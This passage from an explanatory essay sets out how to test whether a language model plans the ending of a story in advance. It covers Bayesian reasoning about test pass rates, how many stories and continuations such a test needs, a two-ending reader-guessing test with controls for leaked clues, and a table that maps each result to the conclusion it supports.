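If 90 per cent of planners and 80 per cent of non-planners pass a consistency check, a pass raises the estimate only to 53 per cent, as with the coherent story earlier. If 70 per cent of planners and 5 per cent of non-planners pass a test, the formula gives $0.7/0.75$, or 93 per cent. Passing the second test is much better evidence of planning, even though more planners fail it.

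Failing the consistency check would lower the estimate to $0.1/0.3$, or 33 per cent, so that check is more useful when a model fails it than when it passes. Failing the harder test would lower the estimate to $0.3/1.25$, or 24 per cent.

The 70 and 5 per cent can be calculated from the pass mark and how often readers guess right. Suppose a pass in the two-ending test means at least 37 correct guesses out of 60. Readers with no clues would pass just under 5 per cent of the time. If planning let them guess right 64 per cent of the time, they would pass in about 70 per cent of experiments.

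But the 5 per cent figure applies only if stories by non-planners contain no clues. If stray words from the instruction let 40 per cent of non-planners pass, a pass would raise the estimate to only 64 per cent. The 0.014 has the same weakness, because it is the probability of the result if readers were guessing and not the probability that the model doesn't plan.

The starting belief also matters. Somebody who began at 10 per cent would reach only 61 per cent after a pass, even with the 5 per cent figure. All these percentages concern only the claim that the model prepares the first half of a story for an ending it has been given.

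### How many stories

With 50 continuations, a share of 60 per cent has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that this kind of noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 200 continuations. They also found that jumps in a curve built from few samples may be just noise. Their experiments used multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so the rest of their advice may not apply to novels. In the invented example, the fall of 1.24 bits is about six times its standard error, so 50 continuations are plenty for that comparison.

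These continuations all come from a single story, and a claim about the model needs perhaps 20 stories from different premises. For one 30,000-word story, 50 continuations from each of the two stopping points come to 1.5 million words, or about 2 million tokens. The ending could also have settled anywhere in the 15,000 words between those points. A design that needs less computation would take 20 continuations at the end of every chapter, then more around the chapter where the counts change.

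The two-ending test needs more stories when the clues are faint. These are the numbers required to pass four times in five, if a pass means a result that guessing would produce at most 5 per cent of the time:

| How often readers are right | Stories needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | about 70 | 70 hours |
| 60% | about 160 | 160 hours |
| 55% | more than 600 | more than 600 hours |

Each first half takes about an hour to read. The stories should also use several premises and pairs of endings, because 60 stories about one lodger might show only that the model has learned how stories with a revolver usually go.

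### From results to a verdict

| Result | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The story has no contradictions | Almost nothing about planning |
| Endings vary at 25% and agree at 75% | The ending settled in between, by planning or improvisation |
| Endings already agree when the model has only the prompt | The model has a habitual ending, perhaps a stock plot |
| Endings agree with the reasoning notes and vary without them | An explicit plan held the ending in place |
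| Readers of the two-ending stories do no better than chance, but can guess endings that a person prepared | The model left no preparation in the first half that readers could use |
| Readers beat chance only when they read stories that announce the ending | The model gave the ending away |
| Readers guess the method in the brother's crime | Words from the instruction leaked into the story |
| Readers beat chance and the controls rule out leaks | The model planned toward an ending it was given |
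| As above, and activations predict the ending better than the text does | Some evidence of an implicit plan, which changing the activations could confirm |

If the controls reveal no problems, the invented model can prepare the first half of a story for an ending it is given. When it was not given an ending, it had not settled on one by the middle of chapter 3, and the resampling provides no evidence that it put the revolver in the desk for the daughter to use.
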